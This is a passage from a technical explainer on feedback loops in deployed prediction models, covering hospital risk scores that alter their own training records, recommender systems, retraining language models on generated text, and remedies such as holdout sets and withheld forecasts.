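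A treatment cutoff can cause the alternation, as the jump at one half does in Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample. Suppose doctors treat everyone in the group if the score is above 25%, and treatment reduces the risk from 40% to 10%. The score then alternates between 40% and 10%. In every second round, the whole group goes untreated because the score is 10%, even though that score fitted its training records perfectly.

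Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect with records from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems. In their first scenario, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. The simulation worked as follows:

1. The researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length and trained a model on the first.
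2. They applied it to the next period and selected some of the deaths it had correctly predicted.
3. They changed those deaths to survivals, as if staff had acted on the forecast and saved the patient.
4. They retrained the model with the changed records and repeated the process.

Even when staff prevented only 5% of correctly predicted deaths, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

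These figures may not measure the self-defeating loop alone, because the main simulations also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died from neglect. This adds a small loop in which a low-risk rating leads to a worse outcome. The patients and their original outcomes were real, but the effects of the forecasts were invented.

In a second scenario, one model's forecasts changed the training data for another. Doctors used forecasts of acute kidney injury to prevent some cases, which also prevented some later deaths. The researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Its training data originally included 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. Preventing 5% of correctly predicted kidney injuries removed 18 deaths from the data, and preventing 50% removed 185. At 50%, the new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors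 it correctly left unflagged fell from 63% to 54%. Developers who had never deployed a mortality model could therefore still train on records that another team's forecasts had changed.

Vaid and colleagues tried adding a column that marked which patients had received care because of a forecast and, separately, dropping those patients. In the first scenario, these measures did not fully restore the model's ability to avoid flagging survivors. In the second, they made no noticeable difference at high intervention rates.

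### False alarms that come true

The loop reverses if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an intensive care model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Staff trust the forecast and give palliative care, which relieves suffering but does not treat the disease. The patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the records.

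In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die without the model's influence. If the model falsely predicts death for 20% of the other 900, and staff follow every forecast, another 180 die. The records then contain 280 deaths, nearly two thirds of them caused by false predictions. A model retrained on these records will predict death more often.

Adam and colleagues simulated this using 31,269 real intensive care records, in which about 10% of patients died. They changed the recorded outcome of falsely flagged patients to death and then updated the model. When simulated clinicians always trusted the model, the share of survivors it falsely flagged kept rising. A model trained once and never updated performed better than one updated on the altered records, although updating was clearly better without feedback.

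This decline may not show up in the AUC. If every patient's score rises but the ranking stays the same, the AUC does not change, even though more survivors cross the alarm threshold. In a test with logistic regression, the AUC stayed roughly stable as false alarms increased. Checking the model against the altered outcomes is even less useful because those outcomes match its mistakes.

In one version, clinicians relied less on the model as its false alarm rate rose, which reduced the increase for one type of model but not for another. This version assumes that clinicians can learn the true rate from unaltered data, which a hospital may not have after it deploys the model.

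In a second simulation study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "error amplification" for loops in which a model's mistakes become true in the records. The opposite happens when a correct forecast helps doctors prevent a death and so becomes false in the records, which needs different remedies. They studied the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true, on intensive care, income and credit data.

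The alarm threshold had the most direct effect. In the intensive care data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of deaths detected) falsely flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold that falsely flagged 9% performed better on average after several years of updates. Larger neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models when the initial false alarm rate was 20%, because they could fit the false outcomes more closely. At 10%, model size made no clear difference.

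More frequent updates increased the damage when developers discarded old records, because altered outcomes then made up more of the training set, but not when developers kept all the old data, including records from before deployment. This is awkward for hospitals, which often have good reasons to favour recent data, such as new treatments or a changing patient population.

Three methods for finding the false records afterwards did no better than chance on the credit data. These errors follow the model's own predictions, whereas random clerical errors tend to conflict with the surrounding pattern. For intensive care, the most effective remedy tested was to discard every new case that the model had flagged, but developers then lose the newest evidence about the patients they most need to understand.

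### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Accurate forecasts can also create a harmful loop. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical proofs with numerical experiments. It uses no patient data and covers a single deployment without retraining. In its main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

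With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each kind of patient, the result looks like this:

| Tumour | Forecast from old records | Survival when everyone got treatment | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Average survival falls from 50% to 40%, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The forecasts separate the two groups better after deployment because one group now does much worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the deployment had succeeded.

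Retraining would not fix this. If the hospital treats only patients with a forecast above 50%, the retrained model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital will continue to withhold treatment from them, and 20% will survive. The new model is performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, but patients are still worse off than before the hospital used any model.

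A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. If it leads doctors to give high-risk patients a preventive drug that nobody received before, and the drug works, the difference in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients shrinks, which lowers the AUC. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on old records and stays calibrated after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes. In the example, the forecast of 40% survival for fast-growing tumours became wrong because the new policy reduced survival to 20%. The theorem assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the new policy treats patients whose forecast exceeds a cutoff. Real policies are usually less uniform. The researchers recommend testing whether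 a model improves patients' outcomes, preferably by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients with other caregivers' patients.

### Evidence from a deployed hospital model

The closest thing to a field observation of a medical feedback loop comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020, the hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward may deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed staff and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next for the patient.

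These responses show far less than the complete trust assumed in the worst-case simulations. They also suggest that many alerts are unlikely to change an outcome, because staff either already expected the patient to deteriorate or doubted the warning.

The researchers used these observations to simulate retraining. In the setting that best matched CHARTwatch, they assumed that an alert prevented the bad outcome for 10% of the patients the model correctly flagged. Each retraining in the CHARTwatch simulations changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. The loss was much smaller than in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, although the studies differ in their models, patients and outcomes. The researchers observed the first part of the loop, from alert to clinical action, in a working hospital. They simulated the rest, so the study does not show what happens to a real model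 over several retrainings.

Two other papers find that these effects complicate monitoring even if nobody retrains the model. *Validation is not enough* warns that when an early-warning score leads to earlier treatment, it may change the outcome the hospital later uses to audit the score. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* models how the measured accuracy of a published model depends on how much an alert increases the chance of an intervention and how often the intervention works. Measured accuracy could therefore fall because the model has become worse or because doctors are using it well.

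Colacci and colleagues also tested a fix. Before retraining, they removed every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. They conclude that this may help, but most of these patients may have been false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without an alert, and staff save 5 of them. The records show a risk of 45%, close to the true 50%. Removing the 55 patients who did not deteriorate raises the recorded risk to 100%. The retrained model might still rank patients well, which is what the AUC measures, but its stated risks could be far too high. To tell the 5 saved patients from the 50 false alarms, the hospital would need to know what happens to similar patients when staff get no alert.

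## Feedback loops in recommendation and in model-written text

Recommendation services have a similar gap in their records. A video platform has data on how users responded to the videos it showed them, but not on how they would have responded to others. Nearly all of its training data are responses to its own earlier recommendations. Language models can be part of a more direct feedback loop, because earlier models wrote some of the text that later ones are trained on.

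### How a display becomes a label

A typical recommender predicts how likely a user is to click each item, and the service puts the items with the highest predictions at the top of the page. The service records a 1 for each item the user clicks and a 0 for each item the user sees but doesn't click. These records are the labels the next model learns to predict.

The display affects the labels because people click more on items near the top, and items that are never shown get no label. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate the effect of position by weighting the item in place n by n^(−0.8). Second place then has 57% of the weight of first place, and tenth place has 16%. Suppose two equally good videos are in the first two places. If 10% of users click the first, 5.7% will click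 the second. A model trained on the raw click rates will rate the first video almost twice as highly and keep it on top, whichever video started there.

As with the market, just fitting the model to past records is enough to keep this loop going, even though training doesn't reward the model for influencing the clicks.

### Simulated audiences

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared, and each user chose one based on its rank and a good but imperfect idea of how much they would like it. They compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes, and averaged the results over ten simulated worlds.

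In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps without personal recommendations, and then observed users' choices for another 50 steps. In the other, they turned on the recommender after ten steps and retrained it at each of the next 90. They used the Jaccard index to measure how similar two users' choices were. The index is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two users each watch ten videos and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or one third.

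People with similar tastes should like similar things, so some similarity is desirable. The researchers therefore compared how similar each pair of users became with how similar the same pair would be under ideal recommendations. When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar, but the excess soon faded. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing without making users any better off. Users whose choices had moved closest to someone else's tended to get less out of the service. A recommender based on overall popularity increased similarity the most across the whole population.

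The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of retraining, because the two versions also differed in how much data the recommenders had before they started. But it does show that users' behaviour can drift while their tastes stay fixed. Someone looking only at these users' choices might infer that their interests had converged, when only the items they were shown had become more similar.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes change. The user has a level of interest in each of 100 items, and the recommender shows five items per step. At level 0 the user clicks an item half the time, and at level 1 about 73% of the time. For most purposes, a click slightly raises interest in an item and a display without a click lowers it, though for some items the directions are reversed. Each display changes interest by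 at most 0.01, but the changes can add up to 50 over the 5,000 steps of a run.

Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests degenerate if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit. They averaged 30 runs for each of five recommenders, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest:

| Recommender | How it chooses the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Picks the items for which clicks raise interest fastest |
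| Oracle | Picks the items that interest the user most at the moment |
| Thompson sampling | Learns from clicks, and sometimes tries items it is unsure about |
| Upper confidence bound | Does the same, but always tries new items first |
| Random | Picks items at random |

The two oracles differ much as a predictor with an incentive to influence people differs from one without. The Optimal Oracle chooses items for their effect on the user. The ordinary Oracle only matches the user's present interests, with perfect accuracy, but the display and the user's strongest interests still narrowed to a handful of items, though more slowly than with the Optimal Oracle.

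Even random recommendations led to degeneration, because the simulated user's interest in any item shown often enough becomes extreme. With a fixed set of items, the recommender could affect only how fast this happened. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's choices sped up degeneration, since it helped find the items that changed interest fastest, while adding more noise slowed it. Steadily adding new items helped more, because the recommender could then avoid showing any one item indefinitely. Degeneration largely stopped for the random and upper-confidence-bound recommenders when the set of items grew slowly, and for Thompson sampling when it grew in proportion to time. It continued for both oracles at every growth rate tested.

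The researchers programmed how users' interests change in the simulation, as Krueger and colleagues did in their simulated news service, so the results compare recommenders but don't show how real users' interests change.

### Experiments on real platforms

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to spend less time on it late at night, so it had celebrities record short videos telling viewers to get some rest. For a week, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users.

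Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that, before the campaign, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and collected few clicks that could have corrected the estimate. The boost put the videos in front of these users, who responded well. Those responses entered the recommender's data, and it kept showing more videos of the same kind after the campaign ended.

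Because the campaign was randomly assigned, it clearly caused the increase. It is less clear whether retraining kept the increase going, since users could have acquired a lasting taste for celebrity videos on their own. The researchers used the platform's logs to examine what the feeds contained afterwards and how the effect varied with users' earlier exposure to this content. They argue that the pattern fits a change in the recommender better than persuasion or novelty. An experiment that kept the campaign's clicks out of the training data for half of the treated users would have separated these explanations more directly.

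The researchers describe the result as correcting an error, because the feed moved closer to what users would click. But the result was a failure by the campaign's aim. The recommender learned from clicks, which don't show whether people who clicked on a video about going to bed then went to bed.

Ordinary product tests can miss these effects. Platforms usually try a new recommender on a small share of users and compare them with everyone else. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a small trial does not produce the same data as a full launch, and connects the problem to performative prediction. The recommenders in a trial may also learn from each other's users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias" and cites evidence of it from a field experiment on a production-scale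 system.

The market example illustrates how much a test can underestimate an effect. Suppose the developers serve many towns that all follow the original rule, with s = 10 and b = 0.5, and they test a version of the predictor that adds 2 thousand to the average count before publishing. They use it in one town out of ten but retrain both versions on the pooled counts from every town. The pooled average settles at 20.2 thousand, so the ordinary version forecasts 20.2 thousand and 20.1 thousand people come, while the new version forecasts 22.2 thousand and 21.1 thousand come. The measured effect is 1 thousand visitors. If the developers launch the new version everywhere, its forecast rises to 24 thousand and the crowd to 22 thousand, 2 thousand more than before the test. The test missed half of the effect because nine tenths of the data came from towns where the new version was not used.

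### Assistants retrained on their own conversations

Developers also retrain AI assistants on conversations with users. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, studies a simplified mathematical model of this loop. In the model, users adapt their behaviour to the assistant, and their prompts only partly reveal what they want. Developers retrain "greedily": they fit the data they have and never try a seemingly worse response to learn more about it. The analysis concentrates on the favourable case where the assistant and its users want the same thing.

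They find that in every version of the problem they consider, there is a positive probability that the system settles on an outcome worse than the best one available, because nobody explores enough to find the better one. In a smaller set of versions, but more than a few isolated exceptions, the system ends up strictly worse than it was before any retraining.

An assistant that starts out bad at legal questions could stay bad at them if users stop asking after a few poor answers. Few legal conversations would then reach the training data, so retraining would improve other answers but not these, and users would have no reason to try again. This resembles the market's problem with cancelled wet weeks, except that here the data is missing because of users' choices. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) adds that a product test may then fail to detect a real improvement. If users have learned not to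 send a certain kind of prompt, a new model that handles it well will look no better than the old one until they discover the change, which may take a longer test or an announcement.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that retraining can leave a system worse than it started, but their proof doesn't show how often this happens. This is the more surprising result, since each retraining uses newer data and nobody in the theoretical model is trying to manipulate anyone.

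There is some evidence that real users adapt in the way the model assumes. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) examined successive prompts that people gave the image generator Midjourney and found that the prompts changed systematically. One possible reason is that users drift towards the wording the system handles best. If so, developers who train on these prompts as examples of what people naturally write would push the next model further towards that wording.

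### Mixing human and generated text

Language models learn to predict the next word of a text. If people wrote all of the training text before the model existed, the model's predictions cannot have affected it. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training "consequence-blind", but notes that the description no longer fully applies once the training data include text that language models have written or influenced.

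The market clerk who lost some of the counts and wrote down the forecast instead created a loop of this kind. Hardt analyses the equivalent for language models. Let P* be the probabilities with which human writers choose the next word in a given context, and Pₜ the probabilities in the model after t rounds. Each new training set contains a share λ of text from the latest model, and the rest is new human text. With unlimited data, the best fit simply reproduces the proportions in the training set, so

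Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

Subtracting P* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error by λ. Suppose human writers follow "a cup of" with "tea" 30% of the time, but the first model does so 50% of the time. If half of each later training set comes from the previous model and the rest from human writers, the next three models do so 40%, 35% and 32.5% of the time.

This is the same retraining rule as in the market example, with λ as the feedback strength, but it has a different end point. In the market, the forecast's influence adds to the stable signal and so moves the end point. Here, generated text replaces human text and the only stable point is P*, so feedback only delays the model's return to human usage.

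That conclusion depends on human writers not changing. Some may pick up phrases from the models they use. If their probabilities moved a fifth of the way towards the latest model's each round, the error in the example would shrink by a factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the model would still converge to the original P*, but more slowly. The limit would change if people did something other than partial imitation, such as deliberately avoiding words that sounded machine-written.

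The error can still vanish when the share of human text falls towards zero, provided that the share doesn't fall too fast. With human shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error remaining after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the error never goes away. Hardt's condition is that the running total of human shares must grow without limit.

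But developers rarely throw old data away. In Hardt's other version, each round adds new human and generated text to a pool that keeps everything. The error still shrinks, but much more slowly, because the early mistakes stay in the pool and new human text can only dilute them. If a fraction f of each round's additions is human, the error after t rounds falls roughly in proportion to t^(−f). When half the additions are human, this is one over the square root of the number of rounds.

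The table shows how much of the first model's error remains. The figures for cases where the developers keep old data are based on the assumption that the pool starts out as large as one round's additions.

| Training data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only, half generated | 50% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| Latest round only, 90% generated | 90% | 35% | Almost none |
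| Everything kept, half of additions generated | 75% | 34% | 11% |
| Everything kept, 90% of additions generated | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| Generated text only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Halving the error again takes about four times as many rounds when half of the additions are human, and about a thousand times as many when a tenth are.

### Why models collapse in other studies

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the best-known result on this subject. In Hardt's analysis, a model trained only on its predecessor's text never changes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such models get steadily worse, which they call "model collapse". The models first lose rare events and eventually produce output with very little variety.

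Most of the difference comes from the amount of data. Hardt assumes that each training set matches the model's probabilities exactly. Shumailov and colleagues consider finite samples, which can leave out rare items. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the items a model generates, a sample of a thousand items has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the phrase is missing, the next model, trained only on that sample, gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. As this repeats, possibilities disappear until only one remains.

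The chance that a particular phrase survives equals its share of the original data. The probabilities averaged over many separate runs therefore never change, as in Hardt's formula. But each run drifts randomly until only one phrase is left, whereas the patrols in two districts with equal crime could settle at almost any split.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit. With a fixed sample size, the curve's variance goes to zero with probability 1. With 100 samples per round, the typical variance falls by about 1% each time and takes around 70 rounds to halve.

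The other assumption that matters is whether the old data is replaced or kept. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset as large as the original. When the new data replaced the old, the models' error on the original kind of story rose each round. When the researchers added the new data to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell.

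Linear regression illustrates the difference between replacing and accumulating data, because its error can be calculated exactly. Every generated dataset contains fresh random noise. If each dataset replaces the last, the next model absorbs all of the new noise in addition to the error it inherited, so the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the dataset from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool by then. Its noise has 1/i of the effect on the model that it would have had alone, and so adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. Over all rounds, these contributions sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

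Keeping old data also gives later models more to learn from, so the researchers checked a case in between, in which the training set grows just as fast but consists only of the latest model's output. The added error in round i is then about 1/i, and the total grows without limit, though slowly. Relative to the first model's error, the results are roughly:

| Rounds | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing generated set | Old data kept |
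|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping old data seems to hurt in Hardt's analysis and help in that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two analyses concern different errors. Hardt follows an initial mistake, which old data preserve, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues follow noise that enters in every round, which old data dilute. They add no new human text after the first round, so the error stays limited but never shrinks to zero. Keeping old data helped less outside language. In image models trained on faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

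A simple calculation helps reconcile the results. If each round multiplies the inherited error by the generated share λ, as in Hardt's rule, and then adds independent sampling noise with variance v, the long-run variance of the error is v / (1 − λ²). That is about 1.3v when half of each training set is generated and 5.3v when 90% is, but the variance grows without limit when the whole set is generated. Even a small share of human text in every round therefore prevents unlimited growth, although the long-run variance may be several times v.

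Shumailov and colleagues' own language experiment fits this pattern. They repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text that the previous version had generated. Performance got clearly worse when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when each round included a random 10% of it.

Newer theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *NOVA* (2026), which studies AI systems that search for new knowledge, finds that retraining a system on its own accepted results can permanently prevent discoveries it could once have made, while including a constant share of data from a fixed outside source limits the distortion. ICTP, a physics institute, reports that Jangjoo and Marsili found that, for one class of models, new data points or a suitable fitting method can prevent the losses from retraining.

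### When models write only the likeliest answer

All of this assumes that a model's outputs match its probabilities, so that a model giving "tea" a 30% chance writes "tea" 30% of the time. Many systems instead give the answer they rate most likely. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose two thirds are nurses and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always picks the likelier label labels them all nurses. If users post the pictures with these labels, and the posts make up half of the next training set, the share of nurses in the data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that chose labels at random, picking "nurse" two thirds of the time, would leave the share at 67%.

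Neither a large sample nor a supply of human labels removes this distortion, because the model reintroduces it in every round. Taori and Hashimoto prove that it has a limit. If each model adds at most δ to the bias in its training data, and each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total bias never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m.

The fraction is 1 divided by the human share of the new data. This is the limit on drift from the market, d / (1 − q), where d is the first shift, δ, and q is the generated share.

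They tested the limit by simulating the loop with real datasets. In one experiment, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the categories they examined, about 70% of the people in the original data were labelled female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 percentage points and half of the new labels coming from people, the formula allows a rise of 40 points. That would take the figure past 100%, so the formula places no useful limit on the rise in this case. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time. When people supplied only a fifth of the new labels, it reached 97%.

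The feedback loop was much weaker in an image dataset where half of the pictures showed dogs. The first model already predicted nearly the right proportions, and after 90 rounds the share of "dog" predictions had risen by less than one percentage point. Overall accuracy improved during those rounds because the models had more data, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

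With text, the result depended on the method used to pick words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences over 13 rounds and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model sampled words roughly according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula had predicted from the first model's error. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search to generate their text, so some of the decline they measured may come from that choice rather than from finite samples.

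People also filter generated text by posting the answers they like and discarding the rest, so the text that reaches the next training set is not a fair sample of what the model wrote. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* describes an earlier proof that retraining on output selected in this way moves a model towards whatever its users prefer, and then examines what happens when the selection is noisy or malicious. For example, a company could recruit people to promote a rival model's worst output. Sincere preferences can cause trouble too. If people mostly share the answers that flatter them, later models will learn from unusually flattering text, even if no training run rewarded flattery.

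## Keeping the effects of forecasts out of later training data

To extend the within-episode cut across training rounds, developers would have to keep the effects of published forecasts from changing what the next model learns. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) defines feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any. This provides a test, because the difference is zero if the cut across rounds is complete.

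At the market, the second forecast was 15,000 visitors, but it would have been 10,000 if the first had stayed private, so feedback added 5,000. Cutting the feedback completely would keep the forecast at 10,000 every season unless attendance changed for other reasons. A penalty on large forecasts doesn't achieve this, because it only reduces how much the enlarged counts raise the forecast. Moving predictors between towns doesn't either, because each town's counts still include people attracted by earlier forecasts.

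### Stopping retraining

The simplest remedy is to train once, on data from before deployment, and keep that model. The market would publish 10 thousand every week, and 15 thousand people would come. The forecast would never reflect its own influence, but it wouldn't reflect any other change either. If the stable signal grew by a thousand each season, then after ten seasons 20 thousand people would come without a forecast, and 25 thousand with the old forecast of 10 thousand. Training on a fixed dataset, as in Bengio and colleagues' design, has the same advantage and drawback for as long as developers keep that dataset.

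Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured how much a model's performance declines as its training data ages. They predicted which children arriving at a hospital in Perth, Australia, would need a bed, and added up the probabilities to forecast each day's demand for beds. They tested the models in chronological order on five years of past records. Nobody acted on the predictions, so any decline came from changes in the world and not from feedback.

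At a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day, the average daily error rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024 without retraining, but fell from 2.5 to 1.8 with weekly retraining. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly, while yearly retraining gave an average error of 4.1 beds over the five years. The model that wasn't retrained still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC that fell from 0.85 to 0.80, but it increasingly underestimated how many would be admitted. In a similar simulation covering 2018 to 2023, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports an average AUC of 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every half-year.

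Some models stay accurate for much longer. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes SPARRA, a score that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in Scotland within a year. The developers trained a test model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy in predictions made up to May 2017. It still needed up-to-date patient records, because scores that were not recalculated gradually became less accurate.

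When they replaced version 3 of the score with version 4, however, they had no training data unaffected by version 3. Family doctors across Scotland could already see version 3 and act on it, so nobody could observe what would happen without it.

The developers propose giving doctors the higher of the old and retrained models' scores. In the earlier example of patients whose risk falls from 40% to 20% when doctors act on a score, the retrained model gives 20%, but doctors would still see the old 40%. This makes the scores slightly less accurate overall. Doctors would also keep seeing 40% even if the untreated risk really fell to 20%, perhaps because of a new vaccine.

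### Withholding some forecasts

Developers can keep forecasts from affecting new training data by withholding forecasts in some cases and training only on those cases. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies this to medical risk scores. Developers choose some patients at random as a holdout set, and doctors treat these patients according to ordinary good practice, without a score. The developers then train the next score on data from these patients and use it for later patients. A counterfactual oracle gets its training data in much the same way.

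Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace the holdout set. They went untreated partly because of their scores, so their outcomes are not a fair sample of what happens without scores.

The holdout set must be large enough to train a good score, but everyone in it goes without one. If N is the total number of patients and n the number in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

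Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n holdout patients. If k₂(n) = c + a/n, so that each additional patient improves the score less than the one before, the total is lowest at

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout set only twice as large, so the share of patients without a score halves.

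Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare holdout sets with never updating and with retraining on everyone. They assume that the true risks keep changing and that the harm from a score grows with its squared error. If the score is never updated or is retrained on everyone, total harm eventually grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With holdout sets and suitably frequent updates, it grows only as N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm.

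Their main example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to reduce their risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The researchers considered a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, which gives 400,000 pregnancies per update. Two estimation methods gave best holdout sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, each about 3% of pregnancies. The expected numbers of cases over five years were 8,172 and 8,164, respectively.

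The cost therefore changes little near the best size. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout set that is slightly too large over one that is too small, because a badly trained score affects everyone who receives it. They had no access to the original patient data, so they used published figures and synthetic records to estimate how the score would improve with more patients. A health service would need to repeat the calculation with its own data.

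### When the effect outlasts the withheld week

Suppose the market withholds its forecast in a few randomly chosen weeks and retrains its predictor only on the attendance counts from those weeks. In the original market, forecasts don't affect these counts, so the predictor keeps forecasting 10 thousand, as a counterfactual oracle does. When the market publishes that forecast, 15 thousand people still come.

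The data are no longer clean if a busy week makes the next one busier. Call the number of visitors above 10 thousand the excess, and suppose that a share m of each week's excess carries over into the next week. In thousands,

attendance = 10 + 0.5 × forecast + m × last week's excess.

In a withheld week, the forecast term disappears but the carried-over excess remains. If the market publishes the same forecast F in nearly every week, the excess E settles where

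E = 0.5F + mE, so E = 0.5F / (1 − m).

Developers who retrain on all weeks use counts that average 10 + E. The stable forecast must satisfy

F = 10 + 0.5F / (1 − m), so F = 10 / (1 − 0.5 / (1 − m)).

A withheld week normally follows a published one, so its average count is 10 + mE. Retraining on withheld weeks therefore gives

F = 10 + 0.5mF / (1 − m), so F = 10 / (1 − 0.5m / (1 − m)).

| Share carried over, m | Forecast after retraining on all weeks | Forecast after retraining on withheld weeks | Crowd in published weeks with the withheld-week forecast |
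|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | No limit | 20 | 30 |

At m = 0.5, retraining on all weeks adds 10 thousand to the forecast every season. Training only on weeks when the forecast was withheld stops this steady growth, but the forecast still doubles from 10 to 20 thousand. If m reaches two thirds, the forecast grows without limit even with this remedy.

The market could withhold the forecast for several weeks in a row and train only on the last of them. At m = 0.5, the excess halves each week. The forecast then settles at 13.3 thousand with two weeks off, 11.4 thousand with three and 10.7 thousand with four. The last option requires four weeks without a forecast for every usable count.

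If the market withholds one weekly forecast in ten, it gets only about five usable counts a year. With weekly variation of about 2,000 visitors, the average of those counts would typically be off by about 900. A single market might need years to collect as many withheld cases as it needs, while a large platform can collect enough in a day.

### Learning the effect of recorded forecasts

Developers can also keep all the data and record each forecast beside its outcome. In Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, a second model learns to predict the outcome from both the features of a case and the forecast that people received. The goal is to estimate

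E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

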